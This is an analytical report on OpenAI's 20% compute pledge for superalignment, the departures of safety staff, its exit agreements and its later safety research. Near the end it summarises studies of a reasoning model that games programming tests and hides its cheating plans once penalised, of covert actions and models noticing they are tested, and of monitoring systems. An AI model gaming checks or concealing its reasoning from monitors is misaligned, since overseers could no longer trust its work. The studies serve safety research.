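### The New Yorker's estimate

Nearly two years after Kahn's report, Farrow and Marantz published the first estimate of the actual share. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told them it received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with the worst chips.

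According to the same article, Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. The article doesn't identify who described that conversation. If the account is accurate, it is the strongest evidence in the dispute because it shows what OpenAI intended. Murati could have told Leike to wait if OpenAI had planned to deliver most of the compute in 2027.

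Thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, found the article mostly fair, though he thought it tended to present things in a suspicious light. He was angriest about Murati's reported answer. He pointed out that the 20% had been OpenAI's own idea, and that people had acted on it before hearing that it couldn't be done. Leike told the New Yorker that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

The team's researchers believed that OpenAI was reserving the better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this, but the New Yorker reports no separate denial of the 1–2% figure. The lack of a denial isn't an admission, because companies often decline to discuss their internal numbers.

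After GPT-4's release, Leike wrote to board members that OpenAI put product and revenue first, capabilities research and scaling second, and alignment and safety third. If his ranking was right, safety researchers could have lost GPUs to either products or capabilities research. The critics' simplest explanation, that the chips went to serving ChatGPT users, accounts only for losses to products.

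The estimate is hard to verify because its four sources are anonymous and nobody has published a budget sheet or usage log. Some of the four may also have spoken to Kahn, so the two reports may not be fully independent. Still, all four agreed on a specific number, and a team that had to argue for chips every quarter would probably have known roughly what share it had.

### Why 1–2% does not settle the matter

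Whether 1–2% fell short of the promise depends on which reading in the table applies. If OpenAI owed a fifth of its July 2023 compute every year, 1–2% is at most a tenth of what it owed. If the compute was to be spread evenly, 1–2% is still less than the 5% due in the first year, the only year the team existed. But if OpenAI could deliver most of the compute at the end, 1–2% was on schedule. Kahn's source had used those same numbers to illustrate how loosely OpenAI could interpret its promise.

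The comparison also depends on which period the estimate describes. On the assumed growth rate, OpenAI's total would have reached about 2.5C by the summer of 2024, and 2% of that is 0.05C, the yearly amount under an even spread. So if the four people were thinking of the team's last months, the top of their range might just about have met that amount. In July 2023, 2% would have been only 0.02C, less than half of it.

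The 1–2% could be a share of all OpenAI's compute, or only of the compute left for research after running finished models for customers. Assuming half of OpenAI's chips were serving customers, 1–2% of all compute would be 2–4% of the compute available for research.

Total compute is the natural denominator for judging whether OpenAI kept its promise, because the company pledged a share of "the compute we've secured" and made no exception for chips that serve customers. Research compute is better for judging how executives ranked safety against other research, because a company can't easily take chips away from its users. If safety research received a low share of total compute but a decent share of research compute, that would point to ChatGPT's growth as the cause. A low share of both would suggest that OpenAI also favoured building new models over learning to control them.

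The age of the chips also complicates the count. If chips on the old cluster did a third of the work per hour of the newer ones, a team with 2% of the GPU-hours had about 0.7% of the computing power. Old chips are adequate for many small experiments, but they are a much bigger handicap for training or studying a model close to the frontier, which needs thousands of fast chips with fast connections between them.

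On the other hand, the pledge covered compute secured by July 2023, which mostly meant the hardware of that time. By the following spring, OpenAI had better hardware. Giving the team older chips could therefore be consistent with the pledge's wording, even if it did little to help the researchers.

### OpenAI's answer to the Senate

In a letter dated 22 July (US Senate, 2024), Brian Schatz of Hawaii and four colleagues asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour the pledge. If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage of its computing resources was going to AI safety research.

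Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company would continue to uphold the promise, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported. He wrote that the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", not to a single team. Altman posted a similar statement on social media at about the same time. Neither said how much computing power OpenAI had devoted to safety so far.

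The promise had changed in the course of a year, partly because of how the senators worded their question.

| | Share of what | For what | Over what period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | Compute secured to date | Superintelligence alignment | The next four years |
| Senators' question, July 2024 | OpenAI's computing resources | Research on AI safety | Not stated |
| Kwon's reply, July 2024 | Computing resources OpenAI had secured | AI safety across the company | A "multi-year period" |

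Kwon also wrote "at least 20 percent", which sounds more generous than the original pledge. But he kept the past tense that limits it to 2023's compute, and dropped the four-year deadline. Someone who read only Bloomberg's paraphrase would think a fifth of all OpenAI's compute was going to safety.

OpenAI has a point about who was supposed to get the compute. Its 2023 announcement called Superalignment the company's "chief basic research bet" and added that many teams would contribute, so the common claim that OpenAI promised the full 20% to the Superalignment team goes a little too far. That reading is understandable, though, because the summary at the top of the same page mentioned the new team and the 20% in one sentence.

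The change of purpose is much harder to defend. The 2023 pledge was for solving the alignment of superintelligent systems, which OpenAI presented as an addition to its existing safety work on products like ChatGPT. Kwon's "safety efforts" cover both, so OpenAI could fill the quota with work it was already doing, including work it has to do before it can sell anything.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback shows how broadly safety research can be defined. It makes a chatbot less likely to give dangerous answers, but also pleasant enough to pay for. If OpenAI counts all the compute it spends on that training as safety, 20% is not a very demanding target.

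### The 20% of August 2026

The same number came up again in a different context after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI described a new monitoring system for its most capable models. It covers all use of Astra with tools, as well as reinforcement-learning training and evaluations in which a model has access to tools, starting with models about as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. When the system flags something, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

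OpenAI estimated that its safety monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as running the models it monitors, with large differences between workloads. The company will not bill customers for the extra compute, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026).

This figure is unrelated to the 2023 pledge. It is the extra compute that monitoring adds, as a share of the compute used by the monitored activities, so if those activities used 30 units of compute out of 100, monitoring would add 6. That compute also goes to watching models that exist today, while the 2023 pledge was for research on how to supervise models that nobody has built.

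But monitoring would count under Kwon's definition, so OpenAI could meet its entire four-year commitment in a single year without running any experiments on superintelligence alignment. On the growth assumed earlier, a one-time total of 0.2C equals about 1.3% of OpenAI's compute in the pledge's fourth year, which began in July 2026. Monitoring that adds 20% to the compute used by the monitored work would reach that total if the monitored work came to about 6.4% of the company's compute.

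The monitoring system is evidence against the broader charge that OpenAI won't spend compute on safety. OpenAI accepted the system's substantial cost and, according to Constantin, also paused reinforcement-learning training of its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It did this after an attack and because of a model it was preparing to release. The Superalignment team could cite neither kind of reason when it asked for GPUs.

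OpenAI doesn't seem to have published any figure since 2023 for the share of its compute that goes to long-horizon alignment research. The closest figure is the $7.5 million it gave in February 2026 to The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute created for independent research, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. That is less than 1% of the billion dollars that the 2023 compute pledge may have been worth. OpenAI argued that developers of frontier models are uniquely placed to do research that depends on large-scale computing, so by its own reasoning this money can't replace the compute it promised.

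### What an audit would have to measure

An auditor would first need OpenAI's contracts with its cloud providers as of 5 July 2023, including delivery dates and chip types, to establish C. The auditor would then have to ask OpenAI which schedule it had in mind when it wrote "over the next four years", and check the answer against internal documents from that summer. A budget plan from July 2023 that showed the team's share rising towards 2027 would clear the company of much of the charge.

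The auditor should next use quarterly budgets and usage records to find how much compute each team requested, was due to receive and actually used, adjusted for chip speed. The auditor should calculate safety's share of all compute and its share of research compute separately. The auditor should also compare the flex requests with those from other teams, ideally research teams of about 25 people, and would want to know who got the GPUs each time a request was refused. No one outside the company has that last piece of information, and it would be the best evidence of whether the team went without chips because of products, new models or simply a shortage.

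People would argue most about what counts as safety research. The auditor could have people who don't know which teams ran the jobs sort a sample of them into categories, such as supervising future systems, testing current models, monitoring, and ordinary training that also makes a model better behaved. The auditor could then publish one total for the first category alone and another for all of them. The audit would also need records from after May 2024, because OpenAI's best defence is that the reassigned researchers kept working on the problem in their new groups, using chips from those groups' budgets.

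OpenAI could probably provide much of this information. In September 2026 it reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter had reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, and called compute a "gating factor" for progress. If OpenAI can count experiments per person, it can most likely count GPU-hours per project. The experiment counts begin seven months after Superalignment ended, though, so an auditor would need old budgets, scheduling logs and cloud bills to work out how much compute the team used.

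OpenAI has good commercial reasons not to reveal its total compute, but percentages would be enough to test the pledge, and auditors could keep the underlying figures confidential.

Some outsiders already work on site. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Checking how a company divides its chips is closer to accounting than to testing models, and these groups may not want the job. But the arrangement includes conversations with employees and a procedure for settling disputes, both of which a compute audit would need, and the pledge doesn't end until July 2027.

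## Staff numbers, departures and exit agreements

Outsiders can't see how OpenAI divides its chips, but departing researchers often announce their resignations online, and journalists count them. These counts are among the most quoted evidence that OpenAI neglected long-term safety work, although they depend heavily on who does the counting and which former employees feel free to talk.

### Kokotajlo's estimate

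The best-known count comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people at the company had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left, a loss of about 14 people, or 47%. Goldman named eight people who left after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike: co-founder John Schulman, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, Jonathan Uesato and Jeffrey Wu. Kokotajlo didn't think the departures were coordinated, and described "people sort of individually giving up".

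Goldman's article doesn't explain how Kokotajlo counted. He still had friends doing AGI safety work at OpenAI, so he probably relied on memory and on what they told him. His total fits other reporting fairly well. Kahn wrote in May 2024 that OpenAI had recently lost at least six safety researchers besides Sutskever and Leike. Adding Sutskever, Leike and Goldman's eight gives at least 16 departures, which is close to Kokotajlo's 14 given that both of his figures are approximate.

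Twelve people wrote the weak-to-strong paper, Superalignment's main publication, and seven of them had left OpenAI less than nine months after it came out. Sutskever, Leike, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov left first, followed by Burns, Kirchner and Wu.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial. In the statement, OpenAI did not dispute Kokotajlo's numbers or provide more accurate ones from its personnel records.

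Even if the numbers are right, they don't show how many people were still doing the work. The 16 were those still at the company, and Kokotajlo said only that some of them had moved to teams where they could pursue similar projects. But he gave no figure for new hires and left out the people who worked on the safety of OpenAI's current models.

The company was also growing quickly, from about 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700 by October 2024. If Kokotajlo's group went from 30 people to 16 over roughly that period, its share of the staff fell from about 4% to about 1%. With no departures, the share would still have fallen to under 2%, so growth reduced it at least as much as the resignations did.

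The estimate also changed as other outlets repeated it. Windows Central reported that more than half of the Superalignment team had left, which gets both the share and the group wrong.

### Layoffs, reassignments and resignations

Words like "exodus" and "gutted" don't distinguish between layoffs, reassignments and resignations. A layoff suggests that the company no longer wanted to pay for someone. A reassignment suggests that it valued the person but had a more pressing use for them, as we would expect if products were competing with these teams for staff. A resignation mostly reflects the judgment of the person leaving, and the company may lose a researcher it would have preferred to move to another project.

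No reports indicate that OpenAI laid anyone off when it ended its safety teams, though it had already fired Aschenbrenner and Izmailov over alleged leaks. DailyAI's *OpenAI’s superalignment meltdown* noted that OpenAI had given no evidence of wrongdoing, and that insiders speculated the company had targeted the two as allies of Sutskever. If they were right, the firings were part of the leadership conflict and had little to do with products.

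Some people belong in two categories. OpenAI moved the remaining members of Superalignment to other teams in May 2024, and some researchers who had worked on the weak-to-strong paper had resigned by late August. A count made in May would have listed them as staying. Rosie Campbell of AGI Readiness resigned only after finding no job at OpenAI in which she could continue her work, so her case is closer to a layoff than the word "resigned" implies.

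Not everyone who resigned was protesting. Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*, wrote that Sutskever's farewell statement seemed to attribute his exit to a personally meaningful project rather than safety concerns. The article also reproduced a post in which the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that Sutskever, Leike, Kokotajlo and William Saunders had all left "over the last week or so", although Saunders had resigned in February and Kokotajlo in April.

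### Where they went

| Person | Work at OpenAI | Exit | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance research | Resigned, April 2024 | AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Superalignment researcher | Fired, April 2024 | Founded an investment firm |
| Jan Leike | Co-led Superalignment | Resigned, May 2024 | Anthropic |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, co-led Superalignment | Resigned, May 2024 | Co-founded Safe Superintelligence |
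| John Schulman | Led alignment research | Resigned, August 2024 | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines Lab |
| Miles Brundage | Led AGI Readiness | Resigned, October 2024 | Planned a nonprofit |
| Lilian Weng | Led safety systems | Resigned, November 2024 | Thinking Machines Lab |

Leike's work transferred most completely, because he joined a rival that also trains frontier models and needs alignment research. Sutskever kept his goal but avoided competing on products, since his new company said it would release none until it had built a safe superintelligence. Schulman stayed at Anthropic for only about six months before joining Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Aschenbrenner left technical research for finance.

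Some people who had left OpenAI earlier went into government or testing. Paul Christiano joined the US AI Safety Institute, and Geoffrey Irving became research director of its British counterpart. Beth Barnes founded METR, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors.

People who move take their skills and ideas with them but lose access to their old employer's models and data. Those who went to Anthropic, for example, could not take the models and preference data behind the weak-to-strong experiments. Leike's alignment research there benefits OpenAI only if Anthropic publishes it and OpenAI uses it. So the field as a whole may have lost little, while OpenAI, whose systems the team had set out to make safe, lost a good deal.

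Some researchers would dispute that this was a loss. Goldman cited Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, who think AGI is decades away and fears about it are overblown. But she also noted that researchers interested in AGI safety developed some of the most effective ways to stop current models from producing racist text or instructions for weapons. Losing those researchers may eventually affect a company's products.

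### A safety team as a retention tool

In the New Yorker excerpts that thezvi discussed, Leike's comment that "it was a pretty effective retention tool" comes directly after the announcement of the Superalignment team and its promised computing power. "It" could refer to the team or the computing power, and either would have encouraged staff to stay.

Someone who believes that advanced AI could kill everyone has a strong reason not to help a company build it. A well-funded safety team gives that person a reason to stay, since the technology may turn out safer if careful people are involved. The team can also reassure engineers who never work on safety, because they can tell themselves that capable colleagues are handling the danger. A team of 25 could therefore help keep many more people at the company.

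OpenAI had used its ideals to recruit staff from the start. According to the same excerpts, programmers took significant pay cuts to join OpenAI, which Altman told them would remain a pure nonprofit. In the spring of 2023 he was discussing whether to endow a prize for alignment research, but he then began to argue for an in-house team. A prize would have paid outsiders and done nothing to keep OpenAI's own staff. However, employees can also study models that the company hasn't released, which is a sound scientific reason for an in-house team, so the switch alone doesn't show that retention was the motive.

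If retaining staff was an important purpose of the compute promise, OpenAI benefited as soon as staff believed the promise, whether or not it delivered the chips. That would explain why a generous announcement was followed by a share of compute that insiders put at 1% to 2%. It would also help explain why the team became expendable. In November 2023 more than 700 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, which showed him that most staff were loyal to him. After that, losing a few dozen safety researchers may have worried him less.

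This account is inferred from one remark by Leike, who now works for a competitor. He described the team's effect and did not say that anyone intended it. Even if the team helped keep people at the company, it also did serious research, as the weak-to-strong paper shows.

### The pull of product work

If product work paid better or led to faster promotion, safety teams could shrink without any manager deciding to cut them. None of the three companies has published pay broken down by type of work, so outsiders can't test this directly.

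OpenAI's hiring plans provide weak indirect evidence. Mediafax's *OpenAI vrea 8.000 de angajați până la finalul lui 2026*, a Romanian summary of a Financial Times report from March 2026, said that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and aimed to have about 8,000 by the end of the year. OpenAI was recruiting up to 12 people a day, mainly for product development, engineering, research and sales. Employees seeking promotion could expect most of the new management jobs to be in those areas, although research could include safety.

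Employees also hold OpenAI shares. In August 2026 ETV Bharat reported that OpenAI had recently bought back nearly $7 billion of its shares, at a price that valued it at $852 billion. Owning shares gives safety researchers a financial stake in the success of the next product. It can also keep them at the company after they have lost faith in its direction, so a low resignation rate is poor evidence that safety staff are content.

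### Nobody publishes a comparable count

Of the three companies, only Microsoft seems to have published a count of its safety or ethics staff. Most of the available figures come from reporters and former employees, and each measures something different.

| Source | Whom it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn, May 2024 | Members of Superalignment when it ended | About 25 |
| Microsoft, May 2024 | Everyone working on responsible AI, including part-timers and people in policy and sales | Over 400 |
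| Goldman, August 2024 | People at OpenAI who had worked on AGI safety, by Kokotajlo's estimate | About 30, then about 16 |
| Platformer, February 2026 | Members of Mission Alignment when it ended | 7 |

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column from March, Olson (2026) wrote that the people focused on making AI safe across the industry might all fit on one transatlantic flight, a rough estimate that implies a few hundred. Microsoft alone had counted more than that two years earlier, so she must have used a much narrower definition.

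Safety staff are even harder to count when they are embedded in research groups instead of a central team, because somebody has to decide whether a researcher who spends a third of her time on alignment counts as a safety employee. A company that wants to look careful can count her as full-time, while a critic can leave her out. A useful figure would give full-time equivalents, separate long-horizon research from testing and product work, and use the same definitions every year.

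### The exit agreements

OpenAI pays employees partly in equity, which they earn gradually over several years. On 17 May 2024, the day news of Superalignment's end came out, Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported that people who left OpenAI risked losing their vested equity, the part they had already earned, if they criticized the company.

According to a Vox report excerpted by Willison (2024), OpenAI's exit papers forbade former employees from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who declined to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose equity that was probably worth millions of dollars. Documents Vox published later showed that OpenAI had sometimes given people only seven days to sign.

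Most technology companies require employees to keep company secrets. A non-disparagement clause also restricts criticism that reveals no secrets. OpenAI kept its clause secret too, so outsiders could not tell whether a silent former employee was satisfied or bound by contract.

The day after the report, Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed", that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that the company was already correcting its paperwork, according to Kahn. Gizmodo then reported on leaked documents in which Altman and other executives had signed off on terms that put former employees' equity at risk. His signature doesn't prove that he lied, since a chief executive can sign documents without reading every clause, but it makes his excuse harder to accept. Vox also found similar language in papers that OpenAI issued as late as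 the end of April, two months after the company said it had noticed the problem.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company also promised to drop the clause from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologized for the distress. In a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles, a spokesperson said the old language "doesn't reflect our values".

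A mutual non-disparagement provision also stops the company from criticizing the person who left. Senior people are more likely to have negotiated one, so the exception probably covered some of those who knew the most. Sutskever reportedly had one, which may be one reason his detailed criticism of Altman became public mainly through court proceedings, since a private contract can't excuse a witness from testifying.

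OpenAI also kept some influence over former employees after the release, because it is a private company and controlled when they could sell their shares. At least one of them stayed quiet about being released because the original agreement still seemed to forbid mentioning it.

### Who speaks, and what that does to the record

Exit agreements discourage critics from speaking publicly, but people who leave for other reasons have less motive to speak, so the two effects bias the record in opposite directions. In a hypothetical example, 20 people leave a company, eight because they think it is careless and 12 for other reasons. Without restrictions, half of the critics and one in six of the others might speak publicly. Reporters would then hear from four critics and two others, so 67% of the people they heard from would be critical, compared with 40% of those who left. If contracts kept all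 but one of the critics quiet, the critical share would fall to 33%, slightly below the true share.

The public record before May 2024 probably understated discontent among former OpenAI staff, and the record since then may overstate it. Kokotajlo illustrates both problems. He is an unusually committed critic, since he refused to sign the exit agreement even though he expected to lose his equity, and he is also the source of the only estimate of how many safety staff left.

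Saunders' case shows how much difference the release could make. In May, DailyAI wrote that a non-disparagement agreement apparently barred him from explaining his resignation. By 4 June he had signed an open letter about the risks of AI, and in August he and Kokotajlo wrote to a California state senator that OpenAI's objections to an AI safety bill "do not seem in good faith".

With so few people talking, reporters and editors also mix them up. Wikipedia's *Jan Leike* quotes Leike as writing that he "gradually lost trust" in OpenAI's leaders. Kahn attributes those words to Kokotajlo, who said them to Vox. A reader who sees both might think two insiders had independently said the same thing.

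Interviews with people who volunteered can't show what share of OpenAI's staff distrusted Altman, but they can establish specific facts, because even a resentful witness may have a document. For example, a few unhappy people described the exit agreements, documents confirmed their account, and OpenAI withdrew the terms within a week. That is a reason to take the same group's claims about computing power seriously, though not to accept them without records.

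The embedded assessors could reduce the bias, because OpenAI's procedures for them include discussions with employees. If the assessors choose the employees themselves, ideally at random, they would hear from people who would never contact a journalist, including those who think the company is doing well.

### The right to warn

The letter that Saunders signed, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies accountable as long as governments don't oversee them effectively. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and no law yet covered many of the risks that worried the signatories.

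The letter asked companies to commit to four principles. Companies would not make or enforce agreements that prohibit criticism related to risk, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay. They would offer an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization. They would let employees criticize the company's technology openly, as long as the employees protected trade secrets. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

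Companies have the most reason to resist the last of these. An employee could be mistaken about a danger, or about whether the other channels had failed, and could expose valuable or hazardous technical information. The letter made some allowance for this by stating that people should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one exists.

Thirteen people signed the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced AI", seven of them by name. All four current OpenAI employees and two of the seven former ones signed anonymously. OpenAI had announced the end of its non-disparagement clauses 12 days earlier, so the clauses were evidently not the only reason people withheld their names. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company who gave his name.

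The letter describes general risks but no specific incident, an omission Platformer questioned in its headline, *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* One explanation is that confidentiality agreements still bound the signatories, because the release from non-disparagement didn't free anyone to reveal what they had seen inside the company. Another is that they objected to a general attitude and had no single event to report.

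The Decoder's report on the letter noted that OpenAI already had an anonymous integrity hotline and a new Safety and Security Committee. Altman was still on the committee at that point. A company hotline meets at most part of the second principle, since the signatories also wanted concerns to reach regulators and an independent organization.

California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, forbids developers of frontier models from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It also bans contracts that would prevent such reports and requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people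 inside the company with the power to act. That part of the law does not protect employees who take their concerns to a journalist, as Kahn's sources did.

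## Research output and safety testing before and after the changes

OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft each said that safety work would continue in other groups after they disbanded their teams. Former employees can dispute this, but some aren't free to talk and others don't want to. Papers are easier to check because they list their dates and authors. If OpenAI had quietly dropped long-horizon research, it should have published less of it after May 2024 or moved to subjects closer to its next product.

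### Counting safety papers

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind between January 2022 and July 2024 into eleven approaches, mostly by reading titles and abstracts. They included only technical work on developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. Thirty-one papers (39%) were about better ways to use human judgments in training, a field that includes the weak-to-strong experiment. Another 19 (24%) were about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to translate the numbers inside a model into concepts people can understand. Ten were about reliable behaviour on unusual inputs, and nine were about safety evaluations, such as tests for dangerous abilities. The remaining eleven were spread across five smaller approaches.

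The study period ends less than three months after OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, so the study mostly describes research before the breakup. Part of the team's plan was to deliberately train misaligned models, and Delaney and colleagues found only one paper of that general kind from the three companies they studied. They found none on controlling a model that might be working against its developer.

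They also asked how each approach helps a company's reputation, its compliance with regulations and the usefulness of its products. Research on human feedback helps with all three. But within that field they expected companies to favour methods that work now over ideas such as debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges the result, because quick returns are easier to justify. So a company under commercial pressure could keep publishing safety research at the same rate while choosing subjects closer to its current products.

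*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a broader definition of safety and included Microsoft and Meta. The study started with 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. A keyword search and a language model picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, and a model then sorted these into eight categories, including alignment, testing, ethics and bias, privacy, and the risks of products already in use. After credit for each paper was divided among its authors' institutions, 16% of the companies' papers concerned safety or reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'.

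According to Strauss and colleagues, companies increasingly wrote about alignment and testing before release, while universities had come to do most of the research on ethics and bias. Only 4% of company papers dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation or persuasion. The companies produced 8 papers on misinformation, compared with 53 from the universities.

Alignment research gained ground, while the subjects closest to the Microsoft and Meta teams' work lost it, which partly contradicts the usual criticism of these companies. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and an ideology focused more on a future catastrophe than on the chatbots people are using. Their definition of alignment includes work that makes a system "functional, helpful, and harmless", which would cover a paper on making ChatGPT more pleasant, so some of the growth in alignment research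 may be product research.

Their data also have gaps, because they didn't collect papers from Meta's website and their database lacks OpenAI's main InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000 citations. Paper counts are also a poor measure of the Microsoft team's output, because its best-known work was an internal memo.

The most useful count of safety research for judging OpenAI is in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The count includes research that could plausibly help prevent extreme harm from misaligned or misused AI, but not model cards, papers on factual errors or research on making models more capable. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the monitoring project AI Lab Watch, compiled the list up to July 2025, and the institute's staff continued it.

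| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| 2025 | 9 | 20 | 9 | 1 |
| 2026, to 31 May | 5 | 8 | 7 | 3 |

OpenAI published more research on extreme risks in each full year after 2023 than in 2023 itself, and its pace in early 2026, about one paper a month, matched that of 2024. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI stopped this research after it dissolved Superalignment.

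But OpenAI's staff also more than doubled between late 2024 and March 2026. Twelve papers a year is about seven per thousand employees at the earlier size and fewer than three at the later one. The field grew too. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences had accepted since 2019. It found 370 safety papers in 2024 and 744 in 2025. Over the same period, OpenAI's count on the institute's list fell from 12 to 9.

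The conference study counted 74 safety papers that included OpenAI researchers, compared with 28 on the institute's list. The study covers more years, uses a looser definition and includes papers led by outside researchers with an OpenAI co-author. Its main results don't break the 74 down by year, so the total doesn't show whether anything changed in 2024.

### What the counts miss

Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety* (2026) reached a more favorable result for OpenAI. Finke used a language model to judge from their titles which of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers were about safety. The estimated share rose over time at OpenAI and fell at Anthropic, contrary to the two companies' reputations. However, the OpenAI sample was small, with 59 titles over ten years, and Finke warned that the measure had only a dubious connection to what he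 wanted to know.

The deeper problem, as a commenter on the LessWrong copy of Finke's post pointed out, is that companies publish very little of their research on making frontier models more capable. Suppose a company runs 100 research projects, ten of them on safety, and publishes half of the safety projects and a tenth of the others. Safety then accounts for five of its 14 papers, or 36%, although it is only 10% of the research. If the company later publishes only three of its other projects, safety's share rises to five papers out of eight, or 63%, even though the company is doing no more safety research than before.

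Secrecy can instead make a count of safety papers understate the research done. Delaney and colleagues noted that some safety methods also make models more capable, so publishing them helps competitors, and that research on defending a model against attacks can help attackers. Miles Brundage thought OpenAI's limits on publishing were too restrictive by the time he left. Safety researchers at Google DeepMind told Finke that getting permission to publish was becoming harder, and Strauss and colleagues saw signs that both companies and universities published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023. A fall from 12 papers to 9 could therefore reflect less research, stricter review before publication or chance.

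Counting papers also gives each one equal weight, though one convincing result on supervising superhuman systems would be worth more than a dozen small studies. A LessWrong post about the Delaney study called the method crude because it ignores the quality of papers and can miss useful work that isn't a paper, such as software or data.

Research takes months to publish. In June 2024 OpenAI published a method for finding millions of recognizable concepts inside GPT-4, and the listed authors include Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had both resigned the month before. OpenAI's 12 papers for 2024 therefore include work by a team it had already disbanded, and the 2025 figure is the first to mostly reflect the new arrangement.

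### OpenAI's alignment research after May 2024

The subjects of the later papers matter more than their number. In December 2024 OpenAI described deliberative alignment, a method for training reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Earlier training showed a model examples of good and bad answers and left it to infer the rules. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of OpenAI's safety policies and trains it to consider them before it replies. OpenAI reported that its models became harder to trick and refused fewer harmless requests. This work involved models near release and improved the product.

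A study from March 2025 is much closer to the problem Superalignment worked on. OpenAI researchers found that a reasoning model had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. They used GPT-4o, a weaker model, to detect the cheating. GPT-4o caught about 95% of the systematic cheating when it could read the stronger model's written reasoning, compared with about 60% when it could see only the model's actions. When the researchers penalized the reasoning model for writing down its plans to cheat, it learned to stop writing them down but often went on cheating.

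As in the weak-to-strong paper, a weak supervisor was checking a stronger system, though no model in this study was beyond human ability. This time the stronger system was doing something its developers didn't want. The researchers presented the method as one of the few tools people might have for overseeing superhuman models. The study counts as long-horizon research, even though OpenAI could use the method immediately.

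In June 2025 OpenAI reported that training models to give wrong answers in one narrow subject made them behave badly on unrelated questions too. Using the kind of tool that Superalignment had developed to look inside GPT-4, its researchers found an internal pattern that predicted the bad behaviour, and a little further training on correct answers reversed it. This was a version of the misaligned-model test in the 2023 plan, but the models were ordinary ones and much easier to correct than a system trying to hide its aims.

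In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published a study of covert actions, such as a model withholding information its user needs or secretly breaking a rule. They used an existing method, deliberative alignment, to train two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and apply principles against such behaviour. Across a wide set of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

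The improvement is large, but the researchers cautioned that part of it may have come from the models recognizing more often, after the training, that they were being tested. Some serious failures also remained. The researchers tested existing models for a danger that would become grave only with more capable ones, so the study falls between long-term research and ordinary preparation for a release.

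By 2026 OpenAI was using this research internally to protect against its existing models. According to the Future of Life Institute, a frontier reasoning model now reviews the actions and written reasoning of OpenAI's internal coding agents and alerts staff to actions that conflict with a user's intent or break company rules.

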